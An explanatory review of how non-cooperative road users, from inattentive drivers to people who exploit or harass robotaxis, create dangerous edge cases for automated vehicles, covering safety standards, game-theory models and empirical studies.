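# How non-cooperative road users expose dangerous edge cases in autonomous driving

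## Edge cases and uncertainty about other people

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Its software uses sensor data about the surroundings to steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers grade these vehicles from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation in all conditions). Driverless robotaxis operate at level 4, which means the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only under conditions its developer sets in advance.

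Road traffic depends on unspoken cooperation. When two people want the same piece of road, one of them slows, waits or moves over. An automated vehicle depends on this as much as a human driver does. A non-cooperative road user does not do their expected part in resolving such a conflict, whatever the motive. Some refuse to yield, some take advantage of the vehicle's caution, and some want to cause harm. Their behaviour puts the vehicle in situations that are rare in ordinary traffic, which can expose weaknesses in the driving system.

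### From sensors to a plan

A driving system is usually described as a chain of modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and type. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning uses those estimates to choose a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The chain runs many times a second, so the system can correct a bad estimate on a later pass if there is still room to act.

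An autonomous vehicle's perception system can locate a pedestrian at the kerb quite precisely, but no sensor measures whether she intends to cross. The prediction module has to infer that from her posture, movement and position, and it may produce several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner must act before anyone knows which is correct. It has to brake often enough to avoid hitting people who step out, but a vehicle that brakes for everyone who might step out hardly moves. The pedestrian is also watching the vehicle, so its actions can change the behaviour the system is trying to predict.

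Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, replace most of this chain with one learned model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The plan still depends on a prediction about the pedestrian, but no separate module outputs that prediction, so an engineer has to infer it from the plan.

The crudest prediction is that all road users will keep their current velocities. Time to collision, a common measure of how close a conflict is, uses this assumption to calculate how long it would take two road users to meet. For two vehicles in the same lane, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second, closes at 10 metres per second and has a time to collision of 3 seconds. A pedestrian standing on the kerb has no time to collision because she is not on a collision course. If she steps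 out 12 metres in front of a car moving at 10 metres per second, it immediately becomes 1.2 seconds. Time to collision therefore measures only existing conflicts and gives no warning that a road user is about to create one.

### What makes a situation an edge case

An edge case is a rare or unforeseen situation that activates a defect or gap in the driving system. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a survey by Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), gives an example of a rare situation that does not qualify: a strange object lying far from the drivable area is an anomaly in the data but causes the vehicle no difficulty. A situation can also be an edge case because it is new. E-scooters were an edge case when they first appeared, although they did not stay rare. The survey defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, where "rare" covers anything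 that would happen often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. There is no agreed numerical threshold for rarity because, according to the survey, what counts as rare depends on the particular system and where it drives.

What people find unusual is a poor guide to what will be an edge case for an autonomous vehicle. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a situation is an edge case for a vehicle if it is under-represented in the vehicle's training data (the recorded examples its software learned from), however common it is on the street. He compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes combine a pedestrian, a pole and a sign, which are all common in any decent training set. But at the fixed sign the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then go, while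 at the hand-held sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A human driver would hardly have to think about the difference. Koopman's other examples include students who run across a busy road from their bus just before classes begin, which any local driver expects.

He goes further and holds that, unless equipment has failed, every mistake an automated vehicle makes is by definition an edge case on which its developers had under-trained it. That is probably too broad. A planner with a rule to yield to any approaching car may wait indefinitely at a junction where nobody lets it in, even if its developers have thousands of recordings of such junctions. The problem is then the rule, and more data would not necessarily fix it. When a vehicle fails in an encounter with uncooperative people, it is safer to look for the cause in the whole system, including what its designers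 asked it to do.

Dangerous edge cases are too rare for developers to find them all by test driving. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) illustrates this with German accident statistics for 2016, when there was one fatal accident for every 226 million kilometres driven. An average driver covers about 0.7 million kilometres in a lifetime, so a test fleet with the same fatal accident rate would have to drive the equivalent of more than 300 lifetimes to expect a single fatal accident. Koopman adds that rare events have a "long tail", meaning that each kind is improbable but there are so many kinds that their combined risk cannot be ignored. This is one reason researchers look for dangerous situations deliberately, for instance with search algorithms in simulation.

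The literature also uses the term "corner case", but inconsistently. In the stricter usage, which Kalisvaart takes from software engineering, a single parameter triggers an edge case and a combination of parameters triggers a corner case. Thick fog would be an edge case. Somebody braking suddenly on a curve in dense traffic and moderate rain would be a corner case, because each element is normal and only the combination is hard. Many researchers ignore the distinction. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies of corner cases in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* and used "edge case" as a synonym in their search. Encounters with people nearly always combine several factors, so it is more practical to use "edge case" for both.

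### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends the driving system to work, for example on certain streets at certain hours, up to a certain speed and without snow. When a vehicle leaves that domain or otherwise cannot safely continue, it may have to enter a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. An operator can use weather forecasts to keep a fleet off icy roads, but it has no comparable way to keep uncooperative people out of the domain, short of closing the street.

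The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component failing. The cameras, computer and brakes all work, but the vehicle still does something dangerous because its design is inadequate for the situation. ISO calls this shortcoming a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that activates it a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. A person's behavior can also be a triggering condition. If a vehicle's planning software is built on the assumption that drivers obey stop signs, the first driver who runs one will activate the flaw.

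The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road participants but leaves attacks on a vehicle's computer security to another standard. A pedestrian who walks out in front of a vehicle, confident that it will stop, seems to fall within that scope. It is less clear whether the standard covers someone who wants to cause a crash, because its definition of misuse excludes using a system with intent to cause harm.

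The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are safe, according to *What is SOTIF*, an explainer from the simulation-software company Ansys. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses at a signal, and tests show that the vehicle stops in time. | A cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, and tests show that the vehicle brakes too late. |
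| Unknown | A man walks backwards across the road while filming the vehicle. Nobody tested this, and the vehicle waits anyway. | Drivers have noticed that the vehicle always gives way, and they cut in closer than its braking allows. |

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as evidence that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. An undiscovered dangerous edge case sits in the bottom right cell, unknown and unsafe. Discovery moves it up to known and unsafe, and a successful fix moves it across to known and safe. People can undo that progress by changing how they behave around the vehicle. A scenario that the vehicle handled safely in tests last year may then no longer describe what happens at the same junction, even though the software is unchanged.

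Rahmani and colleagues sort data-driven methods for finding edge cases by the part of the system where the problem arises. Perception-related methods look for failures to detect or classify objects, while trajectory-related methods deal with prediction, planning and control. The survey also covers knowledge-driven methods, in which experts work out what could go wrong and so may identify cases that no crash database or training set contains. It classifies methods rather than edge cases because a single situation can be rare, dangerous and environmentally extreme at once.

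Non-cooperative road users mostly create edge cases in trajectories rather than in perception. Many perception-related methods flag an input because it looks unlike the training data or because the software classifies it with low confidence. A driver who does not intend to yield looks like any other driver, so a method that checks only for strange-looking images would miss him.

### Uncertainty that comes from people

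Human-induced uncertainty has no settled technical definition. Here it means uncertainty in a vehicle's predictions of the near future that arises because nearby people's intentions and next actions are unknown. It is easy to confuse with sensor noise and with a model's uncertainty about data unlike its training data, since any of the three can make a vehicle hesitate.

Sensor noise is error in the measurement. Lidar produces few data points at long range, so a distant cyclist may show up as a handful of dots, too few to determine whether he is riding along the edge of the lane or half a metre inside it. A better sensor or a shorter distance would reduce this uncertainty.

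When data is unfamiliar, the sensor measurements are accurate but the model has not learned to interpret them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on data from rain or construction zones. The obvious remedy is to add the missing kind of data and retrain, although Koopman warns that this does not always work.

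A man standing at the kerb with a phone in his hand may not have decided whether to cross. The cameras show him clearly, and the training data include thousands of people like him, some of whom stepped out and some of whom did not. Uncertainty about what he will do is hard to classify as purely aleatoric (chance inherent in the situation) or purely epistemic (due to what a model has yet to learn). A better model of how people stand and look before they cross would remove some of it, another second of watching would remove more, and the vehicle can influence his choice by slowing early. The behaviour of people who exploit the vehicle also depends on how it drives, so recordings from before they learned how it drives may represent them badly.

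In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) count the situations in which one system's planning uncertainty arises. They gave an existing end-to-end system a new planner based on diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Different random starts can end in different paths, so the system can produce many plans from a single view of the road. It draws 128 plans, each covering the next two seconds, and software converts each one into a desired speed. The variance of those speeds measures the uncertainty. It is near zero when the plans agree and high when, say, half the plans are to go and half are to wait.

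The team ran this system through 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and inspected the 100 moments with the highest variance. The vehicle was interacting with other agents in 83 of them, and in 36 of those it was changing lanes or crossing a junction. The researchers could see no cause for the high variance in the other 17. Collisions occurred in 7 of the 100 moments, and unsafe behaviour, such as cutting off traffic or stopping for no reason, occurred in 9 more. Wintel and colleagues do not say whether the collisions happened during interactions with other agents.

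This planner's plans usually disagreed most when other traffic was involved, as one would expect if predicting other road users' next move is the hard part of planning. But disagreement is a weak warning sign, because nothing dangerous followed in 84 of the 100 moments. Most collisions also probably happened outside those moments, since the system averaged 1.1 collisions with vehicles per kilometre on these routes, or about 50 over a complete run. This is consistent with Koopman's remark that machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases.

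Wintel and colleagues also tried a rule that makes the vehicle brake whenever the variance exceeds a threshold. With the better of two settings, vehicle collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre on the same routes, but the overall driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9 as more runs timed out. On an easier benchmark, the score rose from 76.4 to 78.1. Both score changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

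The figure of 83 does not measure how much uncertainty real people cause. The other road users were programs, which had no intentions to misread and could not learn that the vehicle gives way. High variance also coincided with the places where the benchmark stages its adversarial scenarios. A vehicle in dense traffic spends much of its time near others, so judging how much interactions raise variance would require knowing how often they occur when variance is low. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance also cannot separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. The system was tested in the same simulated towns where it had trained, and they suspect that it may have tied some of its driving to fixed scenery. A spike in variance on an empty street may therefore have had nothing to do with other road users.

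## What counts as non-cooperation

Unlike those simulated road users, real people have intentions, and different intentions can produce the same movement. A driver who closes the gap in front of an automated car may be impatient, distracted or sure that it will brake. The remedy depends on the reason. A clearer signal might alert a distracted driver, but it would not deter one who is sure the car will brake.

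### Doing one's expected part

Cooperation matters only when there is a conflict to resolve. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses a common definition of a conflict as a situation in which two or more road users approach each other so closely in space and time that they risk colliding if their movements stay the same. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly defines an interaction as a situation in which at least two road users seem to be influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights do not usually interact in this sense, because the lights determine who goes first.

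Cooperating in such a conflict means doing one's expected part. This often means slowing down, but it can also mean going first. For example, a pedestrian who has priority helps a stopped driver by crossing promptly.

Some expectations come from the law. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states that UK drivers should give way at a zebra crossing to pedestrians who are waiting as well as to those already on it. A pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing in front of an automated car is using priority she already has, however confident she is that the car will stop.

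Other expectations come from custom, which can conflict with the law. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018), a survey of research on pedestrians, retells the case of a 34-year-old driver who was extremely hesitant at yield and stop signs. She had four accidents in four years and was legally at fault in none of them. In three, another vehicle, once a police car, hit her from behind. Her driving was lawful, but the drivers behind her evidently expected her to go.

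Automated vehicles can cause the same problem. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* measured the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict point and the next arriving. It raised its cut-off from 5 seconds to 10 because automated vehicles drove so conservatively that many took more than 5 seconds to follow a human driver through a merge. A driver waiting behind such a vehicle could fairly complain that it was not cooperating. Calling a person non-cooperative therefore requires saying what they should have done and why.

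### Five explanations for one bad merge

Suppose two lanes narrow to one and drivers take turns merging. It is the automated car's turn, its indicator is on, and the driver in the next lane should leave a gap, but the merge goes wrong. The table gives five hypothetical explanations.

| | What the driver believes | What the driver wants | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The automated car is waiting for her to pass. | A safe merge, in either order | Both slow down, both start again and both brake. |
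| Inattention or error | The lane beside him is empty, or the car is further back than it is. | To carry on as normal | He holds his speed and does not react to the car. |
| Assertive self-interest | The car wants the gap but might back down. | To go first | She speeds up to close the gap, and drops back if the car keeps coming. |
| Exploitation | The car will certainly brake. | To go first, without a crash | He cuts in later and closer than he would with a human driver. |
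| Intent to harm | The car will brake hard or crash. | To frighten the passengers or damage the car | She matches the car's attempts to get away, even when this gains her no road space. |

Miscoordination is not strictly non-cooperation, since both sides tried to do their part. It belongs in the table because the vehicle may not be able to tell it from a refusal to yield. Inattention does count, since the driver failed to do their part, but it would be wrong to infer a motive from it.

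Assertive self-interest and exploitation have the same motive but differ in what the driver believes about the automated car. A useful test is whether he would have done the same to a human driver. This is hard to judge from one merge, but easier from recordings of many merges at the same place, some involving automated cars and some not.

Self-interest and intent to harm involve different motives, and social psychologists have a measure for this. Social value orientation expresses how much a person cares about their own outcome relative to somebody else's as an angle, written ψ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, use it to create simulated drivers who meet a vehicle under test (the automated vehicle whose behaviour is being examined) at a motorway merge. Each driver tries to maximise

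reward = shared safety + own benefit × cos ψ + test vehicle's benefit × sin ψ

At 0 degrees the driver cares only about his own progress, at 45 degrees he gives both vehicles equal weight, and near 90 degrees he cares almost entirely about the other vehicle. Below 0 degrees the other vehicle's reward has a negative weight, so he would gain from its loss. Wang and colleagues leave out negative angles because they regard driving as non-competitive. Their simulation therefore includes selfish drivers but no malicious ones. Even the most selfish driver loses reward in a crash, because the safety term applies at every angle.

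### What the term means in game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. In this field, a game is non-cooperative if the players cannot make binding agreements, whatever their attitude to each other. For example, two friends who meet in a narrow corridor and each try to let the other pass are playing a non-cooperative game.

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes non-cooperative driving games as those in which vehicles act independently and may not trust each other or share their intentions. In cooperative games, vehicles communicate or coordinate to achieve a shared goal, for example by exchanging radio messages before crossing a junction. Even a meeting between an automated vehicle and a courteous pedestrian is usually non-cooperative in this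 technical sense, because neither can commit to anything.

Engineers use the term in a third way. Wang and colleagues call their simplest simulated drivers non-cooperative because these drivers, which represent inattentive people, follow a fixed speed profile whatever the test vehicle does. A claim that a vehicle handles "non-cooperative" traffic could therefore mean that it copes with people who have made no agreement, people who are not paying attention, or people who refuse to yield.

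### How willing parties collide

In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated merges, two vehicles crash because both try to give way. The other car starts 273 metres before the merge point at 33 metres per second, and the test vehicle starts 182 metres before it at 18 metres per second. If the other car held its speed and the test vehicle accelerated at its usual 1 metre per second squared, both would arrive after a little over 8 seconds. The other car's cooperative driver slows to let the test vehicle in. But the test vehicle's software predicts that other cars will keep a constant speed, so it does not detect that the driver is yielding. The test vehicle accelerates, coasts, then brakes hard, and the two collide.

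The same method found no failures when it tested one version of this software against drivers who held a constant speed, which is exactly what the software predicts drivers will do. It did find failures against drivers who adjusted to the test vehicle.

A subtler misunderstanding occurs when each side assumes that the other already knows its own goals. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, simulate this with two automated cars. A blue car drives straight ahead while a red car merges into its lane, and each has to infer the other's aggressiveness from its movements. A number between 0 and 100 sets how much weight a car gives to keeping a safe distance, with lower numbers meaning more aggressive driving. The blue car's number is 5 and the red car's is 80, but each initially assumes that the other's is 100.

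In the version that fails, each car's software also assumes that the other car already knows how aggressive its own car is. Suppose the red car keeps moving forward because its software still takes the blue car to be cautious. The blue car's software doesn't allow for that mistake, so it misjudges how aggressive the red car is. The red car's software misjudges the blue car in the same way. They collide, although both were designed to keep a safe distance and neither gains anything from a crash.

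If each car has the correct number for the other from the start, the red car yields and the merge is safe. The red car also yields, a little later, when both cars use the researchers' algorithm, N-PACE, in which each car tracks what the other has been able to learn about it so far.

The blue car is highly aggressive by design, so this is not a pure case of two accommodating parties. But its aggression alone does not explain the crash, since the same car merges safely when the information is correct. Soltanian and Zhang also chose starting conditions in which the false assumption leads to a collision, and they acknowledge that it does not always do so. Their second experiment, with 300 pairs of cars of varying aggressiveness at a crossroads, gives a better idea of how often it does. There were 12 collisions under the false assumption, 4 with N-PACE and none when the cars had full information.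 When N-PACE cars adjusted their driving to make their aims clearer, there was one collision at the weakest of three settings and none at the other two.

The algorithm requires information about how the other party learns and what it initially believed. Two cars from one manufacturer could share that information, but a human driver could not supply it. But the misunderstanding could easily involve people. For example, a pedestrian may assume that a car has stopped for her when it has stopped for a cyclist, and then see its next movement as a threat.

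### Crossing as a game of chicken

People exploit an autonomous vehicle only if they believe it will give way. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made an influential argument for why they might come to believe this. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of his journal paper, compares the meeting of a pedestrian and a car at a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table gives invented penalties for each combination of choices.

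| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car 1 | Pedestrian 1,000, car 1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 1, car 1 | Pedestrian 1, car 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable. In one, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields. In the other, the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Which of the two happens depends on what each side expects the other to do, because the payoffs alone don't determine it.

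Millard-Ball argues that a pedestrian facing a human driver usually waits, even when she has priority. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him describing her decision as an "implicit, instantaneous probability calculation" about survival. Most drivers do not want to hit her, but this one might be drunk, distracted or a sociopath. An automated car removes that doubt because it does not get drunk or distracted and is programmed to stop. The best way to win a game of chicken is to be the player who will never swerve, and Millard-Ball argues that an automated vehicle cannot be that player. The pedestrian can therefore cross whenever she likes, provided the car can see her and has enough distance to brake.

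In this illustration, as in the table, the pedestrian's loss is 1 if she waits and 1,000 if she is hit. She believes that the car will yield with probability p and will hit her if it does not. Her expected loss from crossing is then 1,000 × (1 − p). She crosses if this is less than 1, the loss from waiting, which means that p must be above 0.999.

Suppose she believes p is 0.9999. She then estimates her expected loss from crossing at 0.1, a tenth of the loss from waiting. If the car's true reliability is also 0.9999, she is exploiting its caution but has judged the risk correctly. If the true figure is 0.998, her expected loss from crossing is 2, twice the loss from waiting. Whenever her belief exceeds the car's true reliability, she is taking more risk than she realises. The error changes her decision when her belief is above 0.999 and the true figure is below it.

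Experience will not reliably correct a road user who expects an autonomous car to yield. If the car has yielded in all 50 of their encounters, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

Whether the car reliably stops also depends on how much room the pedestrian leaves. A car moving at 10 metres per second that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. If she steps out 20 metres ahead, it stops comfortably before reaching her. If earlier successes encourage her to step out 12 metres ahead, the same car, with the same brakes and software, is still moving at 4 metres per second when it reaches her. She could not have learned from her earlier crossings whether it would stop in 12 metres, because she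 had left more room each time.

### Why people might not exploit the vehicle

Millard-Ball's argument is a prediction about behaviour, and UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports that he had not personally tested it. He said he had wanted to step in front of an autonomous vehicle but always noticed the vehicles slightly too late.

One difficulty, as his remark suggests, is that a pedestrian has to know what kind of car is coming. Suppose that nine cars in ten are automated and yield with probability 0.9999, while the tenth has a human driver who yields with probability 0.99. If she cannot tell them apart, the overall probability that a car yields is 0.9989, just below her threshold, so she waits for every car. A conspicuous label on automated vehicles would remove this protection by letting her tell them apart.

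The law can also change the calculation. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a future in which pedestrians hesitate for fear of a ticket and those who break the rules bear most of the liability for collisions. In the illustration, an expected fine of 0.5 would raise the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9995. With an expected fine of 1 or more, crossing would never be worthwhile. The deterrent works only if somebody enforces the rule, and it does not apply where the pedestrian has priority.

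Whether drivers or pedestrians yield also depends on local custom, the Scientific American article notes. But people may not extend their customs to machines. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. Each participant played a single round of an economic game for money, with either a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated less with the AI agent than with a person, while people in Japan treated the two alike. The game is very different from traffic, where a mistake can injure the person who makes it, but the result is a reason not to assume that pedestrians in Tokyo and Phoenix will learn to treat robotaxis the same way.

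An experiment by Kalantari and colleagues also provides direct evidence that people at crossings do not calculate as the simple game requires. The researchers connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and put 32 pairs of people through 40 encounters each, half of them at zebra crossings. Each encounter began with the car between 3 and 7 seconds away. Both participants were told to imagine they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe. The researchers then compared models that assumed a Nash equilibrium with models from behavioural game theory, which allow for the limits of human reasoning. The best behavioural model had 70 per cent less error than the baseline at zebra crossings and 67 per cent less at unmarked ones. Pairs also differed greatly from one another.

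The experiment used human drivers and nobody could get hurt, so it does not refute Millard-Ball. It suggests that exploitation, where it occurs, will not begin at the same threshold for everyone, since some people will step out when the odds are poor while others will wait for a car that has already stopped.

A developer might try to remove the incentive by making the vehicle less predictable. But in the model from *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018), when position on the road is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for each side includes some chance of letting a collision happen. Intuitively, a player who will always give way in the end has nothing to bargain with. No developer could defend a policy of occasionally not braking for pedestrians, and Fox and colleagues take the result as a reason to look for other signals and forms of control.

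### Merging without knowing the motive

A safety rule can avoid the question of motive by assuming that the other driver will not help. For example, *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) defines a safe merge separately for merging beside non-cooperative and cooperative vehicles. It extends responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that the company Mobileye introduced in 2017. The principles of RSS include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and treating right of way as something that others give.

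In the non-cooperative definition, the merging car must find a gap that is large enough without help. Let T be the time allowed for the lane change, x and v the merging car's position and speed, and y and w those of a car in the main lane. D is the safe following distance under RSS and a is the other car's maximum acceleration. The merging car may go in front if

y + wT/2 + aT²/8 ≤ x + vT/2 − D

The left side is where the other car would be after half the lane change if its driver accelerated as hard as possible throughout. Suppose T is 4 seconds, w is 20 metres per second, a is 2 metres per second squared and v is 22 metres per second. In the first 2 seconds, the other car could cover 44 metres, the same distance as the merging car, so the merging car needs the full distance D at the start even though it starts out faster.

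To merge behind the other car, it must instead satisfy x + vT ≤ y + wT − D. If there is never enough space, it must stop before the end of the slip road and try again.

The cooperative definition applies when both vehicles are automated and can communicate by radio. If the merging car is ahead, it sends a message with its merge point and the distance it needs, and the other car brakes until the gap is large enough. If the merging car is behind, it sends a message and brakes while the other car accelerates. When the other car is "non-cooperative or non-responsive", the merging car goes back to the non-cooperative rule.

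In a simulation with one car in the main lane, the cooperative merge took 75 metres and 3.4 seconds, while the non-cooperative merge took 128 metres and 4.8 seconds. The merging car also averaged nearly 27 metres per second in the non-cooperative merge, compared with 22 in the cooperative one. Lin and colleagues did not test either rule on a real road.

The fallback treats a refusal, a broken radio and an inattentive driver the same way, which is sensible because a car should not pull out without a sufficient gap in any of these cases. But the definition of non-cooperation still relies on some cooperation. It allows the other car to accelerate only during the first half of the lane change. Once the merging car crosses the line between the lanes, the driver behind is expected to brake properly. An impatient driver will probably do so to avoid a crash, but a driver who wants to cause one will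 not.

### Hard cases

A police officer directing traffic may move into a vehicle's path with a raised hand and not yield. The officer has the authority to decide who goes, so everyone else is expected to stop, and a vehicle that edges around the officer is failing to cooperate. Judged by motion alone, the officer would appear to be obstructing traffic, so the vehicle has to recognise the uniform and the gesture. Somebody in a borrowed high-visibility jacket could imitate both.

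**A child runs out after a ball.** This is normally an error. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that children are worse than adults at judging the speed of vehicles and that the behaviour of younger pedestrians varies more. A small child cannot be expected to resolve a conflict she does not perceive, so more of the responsibility falls on the driver or vehicle. Neither the path nor the pedestrian's age is conclusive, because an adult exploiting the car could follow the same path, and a twelve-year-old who runs out to make the car stop for fun is also exploiting it.

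A protester who stands in front of the car and stays there resembles a pedestrian who exploits it, because he expects the car to stop and does not want it to hit him. But the pedestrian wants to cross the road and leaves once she has done so, while the protester wants the car to stay where it is, so giving way does not end the encounter with him. His behaviour is adversarial if making the vehicle fail includes preventing it from finishing its journey, but not if it means only causing a crash. Rasouli and Tsotsos anticipated that people would step in front of automated vehicles to interrupt their operation.

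When an automated car signals to change lanes, a driver in the next lane may keep his speed and leave the gap closed. If he missed the indicator because he did not check his mirror, this is inattention. If a lorry hid the indicator, he may have been willing to make room, and miscoordination is the better description. If he saw the indicator and ignored it, he was being assertive. The automated car's cameras record the same behaviour in all three cases unless they happen to show his face. A short horn signal or an early drift towards the lane line may provoke a response, and a driver who then makes room probably had not noticed the car before.

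### Behaviour and intent

*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) categorises interactions by behaviour, without requiring knowledge of a motive. Its category names describe whether a road user keeps to the right of way, violates it or gives it up, and whether they respond to the other party. Its example of a "responsive violation" is a left-turning car, and its example of an "unresponsive relinquishment" is a person who remains standing at a crosswalk. It also has a category for deadlock, in which a pedestrian and a turning vehicle block each other.

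A vehicle can observe most of what it needs to avoid a crash, including whether another road user is on a collision course, whether they slow down, whether they react when it moves and whether they leave after it has given way. Over many encounters, a fleet operator can also measure whether drivers cut in closer to its vehicles than to human-driven cars. If they do, that would be evidence that some drivers exploit the vehicles, but it would not show that any particular driver was doing so.

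Determining a driver's motive in a single encounter usually requires evidence beyond the vehicle's movement. Movement alone rarely distinguishes a driver who did not look from one who looked and carried on, or an assertive driver from one who was relying on the car's caution. Intent to harm can be just as hard to identify at first, since a dangerous cut-in may be a misjudged attempt to get ahead or the start of an attack. Repeated pursuit makes an attack more likely, and a threat or a later admission is stronger evidence. Rasouli and Tsotsos note that even researchers who study recordings often cannot determine people's motives, and that some ask them at the roadside. A vehicle in the middle of a merge cannot ask, so it has to choose a response that is safe under several explanations. Investigators who later decide fault or criminal charges have more time and can question the driver.

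## What people have done to automated vehicles

Drivers talked about taking advantage of automated vehicles before most of them had seen one. For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a study by the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear, Tennant, Howard and colleagues surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries and held focus groups with 48 people. One British participant expected the cars to stop every time, "so you're going to mug them right off".

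The survey gives that prediction weak support. A quarter of the drivers said they at least sometimes force their way in when two queues merge. Of these, 64 per cent were in the half of the sample more open to automated vehicles, compared with an expected 50 per cent if pushiness made no difference. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see automated cars as easier to deal with than human drivers. But their measure of openness also covered views on safety and reliability, so a pushy driver could score highly without thinking of exploiting the cars. Few respondents had ever encountered an automated car, and their answers may not match what they would do on the road.

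### Strangers and a hidden driver

Moore, Currano and colleagues studied how people behaved around a car that seemed to have no driver (*Defense Against the Dark Cars*, 2020). They fitted an ordinary car with fake lidar and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, and hid the driver under a costume that looked like a car seat. They filmed every interaction and interviewed pedestrians who agreed to talk, most of whom believed the car was driving itself. Over four years and five studies in three countries, the team saw ten instances of what they call griefing, a term from online gaming for deliberately harassing other players. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive.

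These people were strangers on real streets and nobody had asked them to test the car, so the observations are good evidence that some people will interfere with a car they think is driverless. The ten instances don't show how often this happens, because there is no count of the people who passed the car and left it alone. They also don't show how driving software would have handled the interference, because a person was driving.

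The Dutch road safety institute SWOV reports in its fact sheet *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?* that pedestrians and cyclists seem to cross more cautiously in front of a self-driving vehicle than in front of an ordinary one, because they are unsure whether it will see them and stop. But cyclists who had already dealt with a self-driving shuttle liked it better and were less inclined to give way to it, as the game of chicken would predict. If the pattern holds elsewhere, studies of people meeting their first automated car will underestimate how much people exploit these vehicles. SWOV warns that research in this area is limited.

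Developers have seen more of these encounters than researchers have. In 2019, Gizmodo reported that Eric Meyhofer, then head of Uber's self-driving unit, had said people "do bully" the test cars despite being on video. He described drivers who followed the cars closely and sometimes did not let them take their turn at four-way stops. Taking the test car's turn looks like exploitation, but it could also be miscoordination if the car hesitated and the other driver gave up waiting.

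Passengers face the same ambiguity. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users complain that the cars miss unspoken driving conventions, and one describes a car whose hesitation kept it from moving forward at all. A passenger in that position can see other drivers going first but cannot tell whether they are taking advantage of the car or think it is waiting for them.

### Judging and choosing from video

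Experiments can separate people's response to automation from their response to slow or hesitant driving by keeping the car's movements the same. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video, filmed from the car behind, of a car that repeatedly brakes suddenly. They told some participants that the car behind was automated and others that a person was driving it. Within each group, some people simply judged the front car's behaviour, and others judged its behaviour towards "this" automated vehicle or human driver.

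People found the behaviour more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was an automated vehicle, but only when the question drew attention to the victim. Liu and colleagues infer that automated vehicles might need to look and drive like ordinary cars to avoid attracting aggression.

The front driver in the video gains no road space by braking repeatedly, so the behaviour is closer to intent to harm than to exploitation. But the study measured tolerance, and people who mind less when others do this to a robotaxi may never do it themselves.

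Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, asked people what they would do behind the wheel. They used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. Because of the pandemic, participants watched recordings of simulated driving on their own computers instead of using a driving simulator in person. The researchers told participants which cars were automated, and coloured those purple and the human-driven ones blue.

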